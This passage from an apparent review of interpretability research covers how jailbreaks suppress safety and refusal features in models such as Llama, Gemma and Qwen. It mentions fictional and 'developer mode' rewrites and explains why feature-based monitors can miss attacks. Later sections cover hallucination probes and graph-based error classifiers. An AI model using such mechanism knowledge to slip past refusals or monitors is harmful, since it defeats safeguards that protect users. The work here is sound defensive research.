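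About 20 heads in each model contributed less under attack, mostly in the first four layers. Slightly fewer contributed more, mostly in layers 5 to 12. The researchers traced both changes to the words of the disguise, whereas the words of the harmful request affected both groups of heads in much the same way.

Intervention experiments support a causal role for the early heads, but Yin and colleagues do not claim that all real attacks depend on them. The attacks also weakened the later signal. In Llama-2, average activity in the middle-layer heads was 44% lower under attack than on the plain requests, and in Llama-3 it was 28% lower.

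A detector that looks for signals of this kind recognised harmful prompts well without a separately trained classifier. On ten datasets, it averaged 0.888 with Llama-3-8B, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a model built for the purpose. With Llama-2-7B it averaged only 0.752. The most striking result was on one set of disguised attacks, where the detector scored 0.976, compared with 0.270 when a small Gemma model's refusals were used to identify harmful prompts.

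The detector is useful for blocking requests, but it doesn't predict which jailbreaks will succeed, because it identifies harmful prompts whether or not the model would have refused them. The analysis of attention heads can't predict this either, because it included only successful attacks. To find out whether the early heads separate successful attacks from failed ones, the researchers would have to measure them on the thousands of attacks that failed.

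### Features held down by other features

A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other features are suppressing it. An ordinary attribution graph leaves the feature out in both cases. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, developed a score intended to tell these cases apart:

score = drive × suppression × criticality

Drive is how strongly the prompt pushes a safety feature to fire, and suppression is the total inhibition the feature receives from other active features. For example, if two active features have activations of 4 and 2 and inhibit the safety feature through connections of strength 0.5 and 1, its suppression is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4. Criticality is how much refusal depends on the safety feature.

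The researchers used an automated attacker to rewrite refused requests, for instance as fiction or technical documentation, until the model complied. They examined ten features in each of three models. On the successful rewrites, 20 of the 30 features became less active and the other 10 more active. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the top-ranked feature's activity fell from 59.6 to 11.9 while its suppression quadrupled. Whenever a feature's activity fell, its suppression rose, with one exception.

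Some jailbreaks seem to work by suppressing safety features, but not all safety features respond this way. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature that refusal depended on most became 16% more active under attack. Someone monitoring only that feature would have concluded that the model would refuse.

Because of a mathematical flaw, the score can be high for a feature that is neither strongly driven nor strongly suppressed. Swain and Dutta measure drive and suppression relative to the average of the features they compare, so both values can be negative, and their product is then positive. A feature with a drive of −1.5, suppression of −2 and criticality of 0.5 scores 1.5. A feature with a drive of 1, suppression of 1 and criticality of 0.8 scores only 0.8, although it fits the researchers' description of a suppressed safety feature much better. The flaw affects the ranking but not the measured changes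 in activity and suppression.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. All of the top 25 features selected for a defence were weaker when the request was disguised, and only six fired at all on the disguised examples.

Haiku's word puzzle could be an extreme case of missing drive, since the model had not yet connected the dangerous topic with the act. In the fictional rewrites, the topic was visible from the start, and suppression seems to have mattered more. Both processes keep a safety feature's activation low, but a defence against one might not work against the other. For example, training a model to decode puzzles sooner would not help it with a harmful request framed as a story.

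### A common pattern at a higher level

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues argue that different jailbreaks work in more similar ways. Across seven attack strategies and five models, they report that jailbreaks strengthen components that favour an affirmative reply and weaken those that favour refusal. They also find that the model's activations move towards those typical of safe requests, and that this shift correlates with the changes in the components. They track the activations and components through the whole reply, while some studies look only at its first token, so their design is much better suited to finding delayed refusals.

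This pattern is compatible with different causes in different attacks. Any successful jailbreak must make compliance more likely than refusal by the time the model answers, so some components that promote compliance will usually gain influence. The pattern describes that end state, which a puzzle and a fictional frame could reach through different features. A probe trained on one set of features could miss the other.

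A pattern that holds on average may also be of little use for judging a single prompt. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) groups attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, by how much harmful content the image contained or how closely the image matched the text. Groups with a larger average internal shift had higher success rates. But suppose one group has an average shift of 1 and succeeds 20% of the time, and another has an average shift of 2 and succeeds 60% of the time. Within each group, the successes and failures could still have identical shifts, in which case measuring an attack's shift would predict its success no better than knowing its group.

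### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If jailbreaks differ this much, it may make sense to explain each one separately. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* does this for attacks from Kirch and colleagues' dataset. Its method, LOCA, compares a request the model refuses with a disguised version it answers, and changes the activations on the disguised version one step at a time to bring back the refusal.

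To choose each change, LOCA estimates its effect on the gap between the two sets of next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence:

estimated effect = rate at which the gap changes along the feature's direction × difference along that direction between the two prompts

If raising a feature by one unit reduces the gap by 0.2, and the feature is 3 units higher on the refused prompt, then raising it to that level reduces the gap by an estimated 0.6. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates all the estimates, and repeats. Recalculating matters because one change can make another unnecessary.

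On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about six changes restored the refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. The newer method also uses values that the model produced on the refused prompt, which makes its changes more realistic than the very strong interventions on Haiku.

In one attack, the prompt said Llama was operating in a special developer mode. In a middle layer, LOCA restored the refusal with two changes, strengthening a feature for harmful requests and weakening one for harmless requests about code. This suggests the model had partly misclassified the request as ordinary programming help. In an earlier layer, LOCA needed five changes, and the last one strengthened a feature for harmless questions, the opposite of the expected change. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

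The explanation for a single attack therefore depends on the layer, and at least part of it can be unintelligible. The method also counts a refusal as restored if its first token matches that of the original refusal. This test can be misleading, because many replies in Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B opened like refusals but went on to answer. It would also miss any refusal that came later in the reply.

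LOCA starts from a successful jailbreak, so it currently explains failures and predicts only the effects of interventions (grade 2). It could help forecast jailbreaks if researchers collected explanations for many attacks and checked whether similar explanations predicted the success of new ones.

### Refusal features in reserve

Redundancy makes it harder to predict which jailbreaks will succeed, because a model may have more ways to refuse than it uses on any one prompt. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for features that contribute to refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that 77 of the 110 features in their Llama sets and 1,656 of the 2,538 in their Gemma sets were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Some of these inactive features became active when others stopped working, so they appear to act as backups.

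When Swain and Dutta tried to repair jailbroken replies, restoring one safety feature rarely brought the refusal back, which suggests that refusal depends on several features together. Whether a graph shows a single refusal feature on or off is therefore only weak evidence of whether the model will refuse.

The evidence for a true reserve is stronger in Gemma than in Llama. In Llama, about 97% of the reserve features that became active on the tokens surrounding a user's message did so on the marker that begins the text. Each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so that first marker contains no information about the request. Features that fire there can't be responding to the request's harmfulness and may just be reacting to the disturbance the researchers caused. In Gemma, the reserve features fired on a wider range of tokens. When the researchers strengthened them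 at the start of harmless prompts, Gemma treated meditation as dangerous and, at higher strengths, refused to discuss it.

The features are also hard to interpret. Many of their automatic labels referred to programming or punctuation. When Prakash and colleagues asked people to assign features to categories of harm, people's answers matched the categories suggested by the features' activity only 13.42% of the time.

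Reserve features might explain why Haiku refused the prompt with the spaced-out name even though its graph contained no features specific to making the object. Nobody has tested this in Haiku. A test would need to identify the reserve features in advance, predict which disguised requests would activate them, and check whether Haiku refused those requests more often than similar requests that were not expected to activate them.

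## Do familiarity signals tell when a model will confabulate?

Signals of how familiar a name is to a model help predict its errors about obscure subjects, but they are nearly useless for predicting some errors about famous ones. The hallucination circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a reason to expect both results. Researchers have since tested similar signals on thousands of questions, mostly in small open-weight models, using probes and sparse features instead of attribution graphs.

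### What the circuit implies

In Haiku, recognising a name suppresses a default tendency to decline. If that were the whole mechanism, every question about a name would fall into one of four cases:

| | Model has the fact | Model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the name | Correct answer | Invented answer |
| Does not recognise the name | Declines | Declines |

Given this circuit, errors should cluster on names the model recognises but for which it lacks the requested fact. This prediction covers questions nobody has asked yet, so a good test of it could reach grade 4.

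A familiarity signal alone can't identify the questions where a model recognizes the subject but lacks the fact, because recognition is just as high when the model has the fact. A forecaster would also need some measure of whether the model has it.

Many models don't decline this reliably. A model that answers whether or not it recognises the name will also make errors about obscure names. Low familiarity is then a useful warning of those errors, though it should still miss errors about famous names.

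A single overall score can hide this. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions correctly, all about names with a familiarity of 9. It makes 80 errors about names with a familiarity of 1 and 20 about names with a familiarity of 9. If we treat low familiarity as a sign of risk, the AUROC is 1.0 for the obscure errors and 0.5 for the famous ones, since ties count as half. The overall AUROC is an average weighted by each group's share of the errors:

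overall AUROC = 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

Even with a score as high as 0.9, the signal does not show which answers about famous names are wrong. To test the prediction properly, researchers have to score those errors separately from the rest.

### Errors with and without a false association

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) did something similar. They distinguish between unassociated and associated hallucinations. In an unassociated hallucination, a model might give Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a woman it has no information about. In an associated hallucination, the same model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, because the two names often appear together in its training data.

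For the experiment, they had Meta's Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares the predictions before blocking (p) and after (q) with the average of the two (m):

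JS = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m)

With only two possible answers, the JS divergence is about 0.37 if blocking cuts the probability of one from 90% to 10%, and about 0.001 if blocking cuts it from 50% to 45%. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. There were 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

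The researchers then tested five ways of telling errors from correct answers. Three were probes, which they trained on 1,000 errors of one type and 1,000 correct answers and tested on 200 of each. The other two were simple measures that don't require the model's activations.

| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
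| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The signals detect associated errors poorly because Llama produces them in much the same way as it recalls facts. In the middle layers, attention carries about as much information from the name when Llama makes an associated error as when it answers correctly, and much less when it makes an unassociated error. By layer 25, the activations for associated errors and correct answers overlap almost completely. Their separation score is 0.002, compared with 0.40 for unassociated errors and correct answers, where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are distinct. Llama is also about as confident in its associated errors as in its correct answers, so the probability of an answer is no better than a guess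 at telling them apart.

Detection worked much better for unassociated errors than for associated ones. At one threshold, it caught 87% of unassociated errors while wrongly flagging about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%.

Wikipedia page views identified the unassociated errors nearly as well as probes trained on Llama's activations, which scored only 0.04 to 0.06 higher.

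### Did errors cluster on famous names?

Llama made errors about twice as often for the least popular people as for the most popular. For the least popular, 5% of its answers were correct, 94% were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

This doesn't refute the Haiku circuit. The prediction of clustering depends on the model declining when it doesn't recognise a name, but the version of Llama in this experiment hadn't been trained as an assistant and was completing sentences.

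Even among the most popular people in the dataset, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones. Associated errors may still matter more to users than their share of the dataset suggests, because people tend to ask about well-known subjects.

Cheang and colleagues then tried to train the model to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type. It also declined 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had been answering correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

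The labels are less certain than they sound. The blocking test shows that an answer depends on the person's name, but not that the model has learned a false association with that person. The answer would also depend on the name if the model guessed a father's surname from his child's. Some "associated" errors may therefore be educated guesses about people the model has learned little about. The dataset also covers only four kinds of fact, all about people.

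Haiku's claim that Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper looks like an associated error, although nobody ran the blocking test on it in the original study. If it is an associated error, these results suggest that a probe would have had trouble distinguishing it from a correct answer.

### A famous landmark in Arabic

A small, informal experiment with the base version of Gemma 2 2B suggests that a model can recognise the same name in two languages but give the right fact in only one. In English, the model's most likely completion for the location of the Eiffel Tower was Paris, at 47%. In Arabic it was Dubai, at 32%. No completion got more than 9% for an invented tower in Arabic, so the model seems to have recognised the real landmark. A monitor that treated familiarity as a sign of a correct answer would probably have passed the Arabic one.

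The experiment also took the features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for the fictional Michael Batkin and added them to the prompt about Batkin. In English, doubling their usual strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top answer. In Arabic, the word for "ball" rose from 18.7% to 28.0% at the usual strength but fell to 5.2% at double strength. An intervention tuned in English may therefore fail in another language.

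This is weak evidence, from only three pairs of names in Arabic. In a control test, removing thousands of random features damaged the answer about Jordan roughly as much as removing the features specific to him, so the experiment didn't isolate a recognition circuit.

### A feature for missing information

Ferrando and colleagues, who found the known-entity features in Gemma 2, also tested directly whether a feature could predict errors. For this test they searched for a new feature instead of using the known-entity one. They looked in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, at a token just before the answer, where the model has already read the whole question. They left out questions that the model declined, and dropped basketball players because it declined nearly all questions about them.

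To choose the feature, they compared its activity before correct and wrong answers:

t = (average activity before correct answers − average activity before errors) ÷ standard error of the difference

A large value means the gap is big compared with the random variation. They computed t separately for films, cities and songs and picked the feature with the best result on its worst category, so that it would work for all three.

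On other text, the feature they found activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Its AUROC on held-out questions was 0.732.

They also report an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was wrong. If half the answers were wrong, a detector that flagged every answer would score 0.67.

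This result qualifies as grade 4 because the feature is measured before the answer and tested on new names of familiar types. The result is modest, and the researchers report it without a simple baseline such as the popularity of the name. Because the feature depends on the whole question, it could in principle detect that a fact is missing even when the name is famous, but the results don't break down the errors in a way that would show whether it does.

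Asking the model instead can be unreliable. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given film, song, city or player, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

### What the question gives away

A predictor can also do well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe that distinguishes history questions from science questions will predict many of its errors. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much of a probe's success comes from such clues.

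The subject is one such clue. The form of the question is another, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time. Faulty answer keys add a third, because a probe can learn which kinds of question have them. For example, a dataset that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field will mark "mathematics" as an error.

To estimate the effect, they used a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which turns a question into a vector but holds very little factual knowledge. They trained a predictor on these vectors to guess whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The predictor never saw Llama's activations, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. They then subtracted:

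contribution of self-knowledge ≈ AUROC of a probe on the model's activations − AUROC of the question-only predictor

They also repeated the test with separate domains for training and testing, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning which subjects the model was bad at. The table shows the results for ParaRel, which has short factual questions, and Explain, which asks for longer answers.

| Dataset | Probe on activations | Question only | Difference |
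|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Explain, same domains | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

The probe's score falls from 0.888 to 0.703 on subjects absent from its training data, so the higher score alone doesn't show that it is ready for use. The activations still improve predictions on these new subjects, so the probe isn't relying only on the question. They help more in new domains than in familiar ones on ParaRel, but less on Explain.

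The subtraction is only a rough guide. AUROC can't exceed 1.0, so with an AUROC of 0.826 from the question alone, the activations can add at most 0.174. The probe and the encoder may also pick up some of the same information in different ways.

The harder problem for familiarity signals is that a name's fame is partly a property of the question. An encoder may be able to detect from the question's text that it is about somebody famous, and page views also indicate fame. A known-entity feature has to predict confabulation better than either of these to show that looking inside the model is useful.

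Seo and colleagues also found a method that takes little compute and generalizes better than the probe. They told Llama to answer in one word and used its confidence in the first token. This scored 0.692 on familiar ParaRel domains, far below the probe, and 0.731 on new domains, slightly above it. A safety team that expects unfamiliar questions might therefore do as well with the model's output probabilities as with a probe on its activations.

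### Answers a model can decode but does not give

A model may recognise the name and have the fact, yet still fail to answer correctly. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 500 factual questions to each of eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model did not rank the first token of the correct answer highest, they looked for that token in its middle layers.

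They used three methods. The simplest, called the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. The correct token counted as readable if it scored higher than up to eight wrong answers to the same kind of question. This method found it in 23% to 42% of the failures. A trained probe found it in 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. The methods often disagreed about individual questions, and all three agreed that the token was readable in only 10% to 16% of failures.

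The model gives the wrong answer in these cases because another token scores higher. Ruscio and Thompson split each token's final score into the model's average preference for it across questions and a part specific to the question. Suppose the average preference gives London 5 points and Leeds 3, and a question about someone born in Leeds adds 2 to London and 3 to Leeds. London wins 7 to 6, even though the question-specific part is higher for Leeds. In 67% to 82% of failures, the average preference was higher for the wrong answer. This preference correlated with how common the tokens are in ordinary text, but removing the direction linked to frequency corrected the first token in at most 5.4% of failures.

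When the researchers instead raised support for the correct token to a level typical of the model's successes, that token ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures. Only 30.5% to 38.0% of the full answers were then correct, because the model often continued the right first token with the wrong words. The method requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't forecast errors.

Their comparison of different prompts is more relevant to familiarity. For each model, they found 18 to 45 cases where it answered a question correctly with one format or instruction and wrongly with another, even though the name and the fact were the same. A signal that measures only how familiar the name is should therefore predict about the same risk for both versions, and it will be wrong about one of them.

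The model's activations did differ between the two versions. When the researchers copied end-of-prompt activations from the successful version into the failing one, at layers before the last quarter, the correct token ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying activations from a different question had this effect in at most 12%. A probe at the end of the prompt might therefore detect a difference that a known-entity feature would miss, though this experiment didn't test such a probe.

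### Features for particular mistakes

If general familiarity is too blunt, features tied to specific kinds of error might work better. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a detector from 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. They first found the layers in which activations for false answers moved furthest from the average for true ones, which were layers 23 to 35. They then scored each feature in those layers by how much it favoured the wrong answer over the right one:

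contribution = feature activation × (decoder vector · (output vector of the wrong token − output vector of the right token))

For example, if a feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.7 with the wrong token's output vector and 0.2 with the right one's, its contribution is 2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 1. They trained a linear classifier on the features with the largest average contributions, using 1,440 examples from the HaluEval dataset. They tested it on 360 more HaluEval examples and on 4,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

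| Method | AUROC on HaluEval | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope, a detector that uses ordinary activations | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on ordinary activations | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers | 0.628 | 0.719 |
| 100 random sparse features from the same layers | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The random-feature control shows that the choice of features matters. But the advantage over HaloScope shrinks from 0.085 on HaluEval, which resembles the training set, to 0.015 on TriviaQA, a new dataset. With 2,000 true and 2,000 false answers, each TriviaQA score has a standard error of about 0.007, so chance might explain much of the remaining gap.

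Chen and colleagues inspected a few of the features. One fired on answers that wrongly gave the year as 1993, and others fired when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Tolkien with Rowling. This approach is promising because a familiarity signal should miss confusions between famous people. But the researchers chose these features partly because their strongest examples were hallucinations, and they don't report separate results for famous and obscure subjects.

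They present the method as a way to flag errors before the model finishes answering. But the classifier they describe judges a prompt together with a candidate answer, so by the standard used here it detects errors rather than predicting them.

### Confident errors and expressed uncertainty

Some detectors also score well partly because they flag replies that a user would already know to doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models, separating replies that expressed uncertainty from confident wrong answers. The detection methods flagged the uncertain replies more often than the confident errors. A benchmark that counts "I'm not sure, but maybe" as a hallucination will therefore make a detector look more useful than it is.

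They also divided the confident errors by whether rewording the question, or changing the instruction or sampling settings, ever produced the correct answer. For errors that none of these changes corrected, signals from inside the model were more informative than signals from its output. Cheang and colleagues found a similar gap for associated errors, where the best probe scored 0.69 and the probability of the answer scored 0.49. Internal signals can therefore be too weak to rely on even when they are the best available.

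Knowing more facts is also different from guessing less, and at least one ranking of current models scores the two separately. The October 2026 version of the overall index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to avoiding hallucination on the same test. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy on this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The accuracy ranking alone doesn't measure how often Astra guesses when it lacks the answer.

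Neither score shows whether a model guesses more about familiar names, but a tester could find out from the model's replies alone. For Astra, the tester could check whether the questions it got wrong were about more popular subjects than the questions it declined. They should be if recognizing a subject makes Astra less likely to decline, as seems to happen in Haiku.

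## Can a classifier trained on attribution graphs forecast errors on new inputs?

A classifier trained on attribution graphs can forecast errors on new problems of the kind it was trained on, though often with many false alarms. On a different kind of problem, it usually does worse than simple measures of the language model's confidence. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They computed a graph for each step of reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B wrote on three kinds of problem, then trained a classifier to tell wrong steps from correct ones.

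### From a graph to a list of numbers

The dataset has about 290,000 steps, far too many for anyone to read the graphs by hand. Zhao and colleagues therefore reduced each graph to a list of numbers. They built a replacement model for Llama and computed a pruned graph at the last token of each step. The numbers belong to three families:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Global statistics | Number of active features, probability of the likeliest next token, entropy of the output |
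| Node statistics | Average and maximum activation, influence of the error nodes, number of active features in each layer |
| Topology | Density, number of disconnected pieces, shortest path from an input token to the output |

Entropy measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

entropy = −(sum over possible next tokens of p × log p)

If there are two possible tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is about 0.33. If both have 50%, it is about 0.69. Density is the share of possible edges that are present:

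density = edges ÷ (nodes × (nodes − 1))

A graph with 5 nodes and 6 edges has a density of 6/20, or 0.3.

The list does not record which features were active, so two graphs of similar size and shape produce similar numbers even if one comes from an addition and the other from a multiplication. The classifier is a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it.

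Two of the tasks were artificial: evaluating arithmetic expressions made of single-digit numbers, and evaluating logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". A larger model and a computer program judged each step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the two agreed. The third task was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, where only the larger model judged the steps. In all three tasks, the researchers discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be a correct calculation with a wrong number.

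### Scores and false alarms

The graph classifier had a higher AUROC than every other method the researchers tried:

| Task | Share of steps that were wrong | Graph classifier | Best other method | Better of two trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.544 |
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.536 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.560 |

On each task, the best of the other methods used only the model's output. For Boolean logic, this was the probability of the most likely next token. For the other two tasks, it was energy, which combines the raw scores of all possible next tokens. The Boolean result is the least certain because only about 250 steps in the dataset were wrong. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which would contain about 50 wrong steps and give the AUROC a standard error of about 0.04.

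The classifier scores impressively on arithmetic but would be hard to use on GSM8K. To catch 95% of the wrong GSM8K steps, it has to flag 79.61% of the correct ones. The dataset has about 71 wrong steps for every 1,000 correct ones, so the classifier would catch about 67 errors and raise about 796 false alarms. Only about 8% of the flagged steps would contain an error, compared with 6.6% of all steps.

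The classifier does better when it doesn't have to catch 95% of errors. Averaged over all detection levels, 14.3% of its flags on GSM8K are correct, about twice the rate from random picking. On arithmetic, 28.9% are correct, compared with 1.2% from random picking.

Some overlap between right and wrong steps may be unavoidable with these measurements. When Zhao and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. Some correct steps had graphs unlike those of any error, so the classifier may be better at recognizing correct steps than at finding mistakes. Wrong labels may also lower the GSM8K score. In a check on the two artificial tasks, people agreed with the larger model's judgments on 84.1% of steps. Most of the disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier error, and the researchers later removed such steps.

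### Graphs computed before the step

The results so far are detection rather than prediction, because the graph comes from the end of a step that the model has already written. But the researchers also tried computing the graph one step earlier, at the last token of the previous step or, for the first step, at the end of the question:

| Task | Graph before the step | Graph after the step |
|---|---|---|
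| Arithmetic | 0.860 | 0.925 |
| Boolean logic | 0.687 | 0.759 |
| GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.702 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the later graph is better, which is true for checking finished work. For forecasting, the earlier graph is more interesting, and using it sacrifices surprisingly little performance. On GSM8K, waiting for the step did not improve the AUROC, although at 95% detection the earlier graph wrongly flagged 85.29% of correct steps, more than the later graph did. On arithmetic, the earlier graph did better than all the non-graph methods, even though those methods could read the finished step. This is a grade 4 result because the ranking exists before the model writes the step.

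It is less clear what the classifier detects in the earlier graph. Some steps are harder than others, and the text already written may indicate that a hard one is coming, such as a product of two large numbers. A classifier that recognised hard steps would forecast many errors without detecting anything wrong in the model's computation. Seo and colleagues found a similar problem with hallucination probes, where a predictor given only the question did nearly as well on some datasets. Zhao and colleagues do not report the equivalent check, which would be to predict errors using only the size of the numbers and the position of the step in the solution.

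### New kinds of problem

To see whether errors look alike across tasks, the researchers trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others:

| Training data | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Boolean logic | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
| GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |
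| None (best method without a graph) | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.626 |

Of the six transfers to a new task, only the one from arithmetic to Boolean logic beat the best method that doesn't use a graph. GSM8K problems consist largely of arithmetic, yet a classifier trained on arithmetic scored just 0.570 on them. A classifier trained on Boolean logic scored 0.444 on GSM8K, which is worse than guessing, so the graph properties associated with errors in logic were slightly more common in correct steps of the word problems.

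The ranking itself failed to transfer. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a badly placed one can't be the cause here, though it might explain some of the probes' failures on new jailbreak methods.

Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance. This helps developers who can collect labelled errors for each task, but it doesn't show that the classifier would work on a fourth task. By the standard used here, the method reaches grade 4 and mostly fails at grade 5.

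*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a second test of transfer. It applied the same approach to short computer programs written by the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The researchers computed a graph for each line and trained a separate classifier for each programming language. The AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.722 for C++ and 0.681 for Java, while the best other method for each language scored 0.514, 0.591 and 0.575. When the researchers trained on one language and tested on another, the AUROC fell to between 0.532 and 0.622.

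He and colleagues call this transfer robust because every score was higher than a simple confidence measure's. Five of the six also exceeded the best method that didn't use a graph, though one did so by only 0.003. The programming tasks were the same in all three languages, which should have made transfer easier. If the classifier had learned what faulty logic looks like inside the model, a change of syntax should not have lowered its scores so much.

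### Lines that come after an error

The scores within each language are also hard to interpret because of how the researchers labelled the lines. They asked GPT-4o to check each program and told it that every line after the first violation of the requirements is also wrong. If a ten-line program has its first violation on line 6, lines 1 to 5 count as correct and lines 6 to 10 as wrong, so line number alone would rank this program's lines perfectly.

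Line numbers would predict errors less well across many programs, since the first error falls in different places and some programs have none. But the classifier has indirect access to line numbers, because one of its inputs is the total number of active features, which tends to grow with the length of the text. The AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs got longer. The researchers attribute this to richer internal activity, but a classifier that had partly learned to count lines could show the same trend. A baseline that used only the line number would help to distinguish these explanations.

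The problem is smaller in the reasoning study because Zhao and colleagues removed the steps after an error. A step's position could still carry some information, since a wrong step is always the last one kept from its solution.

### Retrieved documents and images

Two other studies applied graph classifiers to hallucination or something close to it. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that Llama 3 8B answered using retrieved documents. Models often get such questions wrong even when the documents contain the answer. The nodes in the study's graphs are tokens rather than features, and each edge sums the influence of one token's features on another's.

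For each of three sets of questions, researchers took 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, trained a neural network on the attribution graphs of half of them, and tested it on the rest. On average, its accuracy was 11.53% better than that of a baseline in which Llama judged its own answer. The researchers don't report training the classifier on one set of questions and testing it on another. The graphs of correct answers tended to have longer paths, more connections between tokens, and less influence concentrated on a single token. Correct answers also relied more on the middle layers, while wrong answers relied more on early ones.

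*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis et al., 2026) studied 150 answers about images from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which GPT-5 had helped label as hallucinated (100) or correct (50). A classifier with five inputs, such as average path length and average distance between connected tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.68. With so few examples, the standard error is about 0.04, so the signal is probably real but weak. The average differences were small. Paths had 3.138 nodes in correct answers and 3.129 in hallucinated ones, and the distance between connected tokens was 69.6 in correct answers and 64.5 in hallucinated ones. That distance could also depend on the length of the question and answer, so length is again a baseline worth testing.

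The four studies differ in what they can show about the value of a graph:

| What the classifier judges | Result | Output confidence among its inputs | Compared with a trained probe | Tested before the answer or step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of reasoning | AUROC of 0.702 to 0.925 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lines of code | AUROC of 0.681 to 0.799 | Yes | No | No |
| Answers based on documents | Accuracy 11.53% better than self-judging | No | No | No |
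| Answers about images | AUROC of 0.68 | No | No | No |

### What the graph adds to simpler signals

The graph classifiers for reasoning and code include the model's output confidence among their inputs, so part of their success might have nothing to do with the graph. Zhao and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by removing one family of inputs at a time:

| Inputs | AUROC | Correct steps flagged at 95% detection |
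|---|---|---|
| All three families | 0.925 | 37.1% |
| Without global statistics | 0.896 | 44.5% |
| Without node statistics | 0.883 | 49.1% |
| Without topology | 0.909 | 39.2% |

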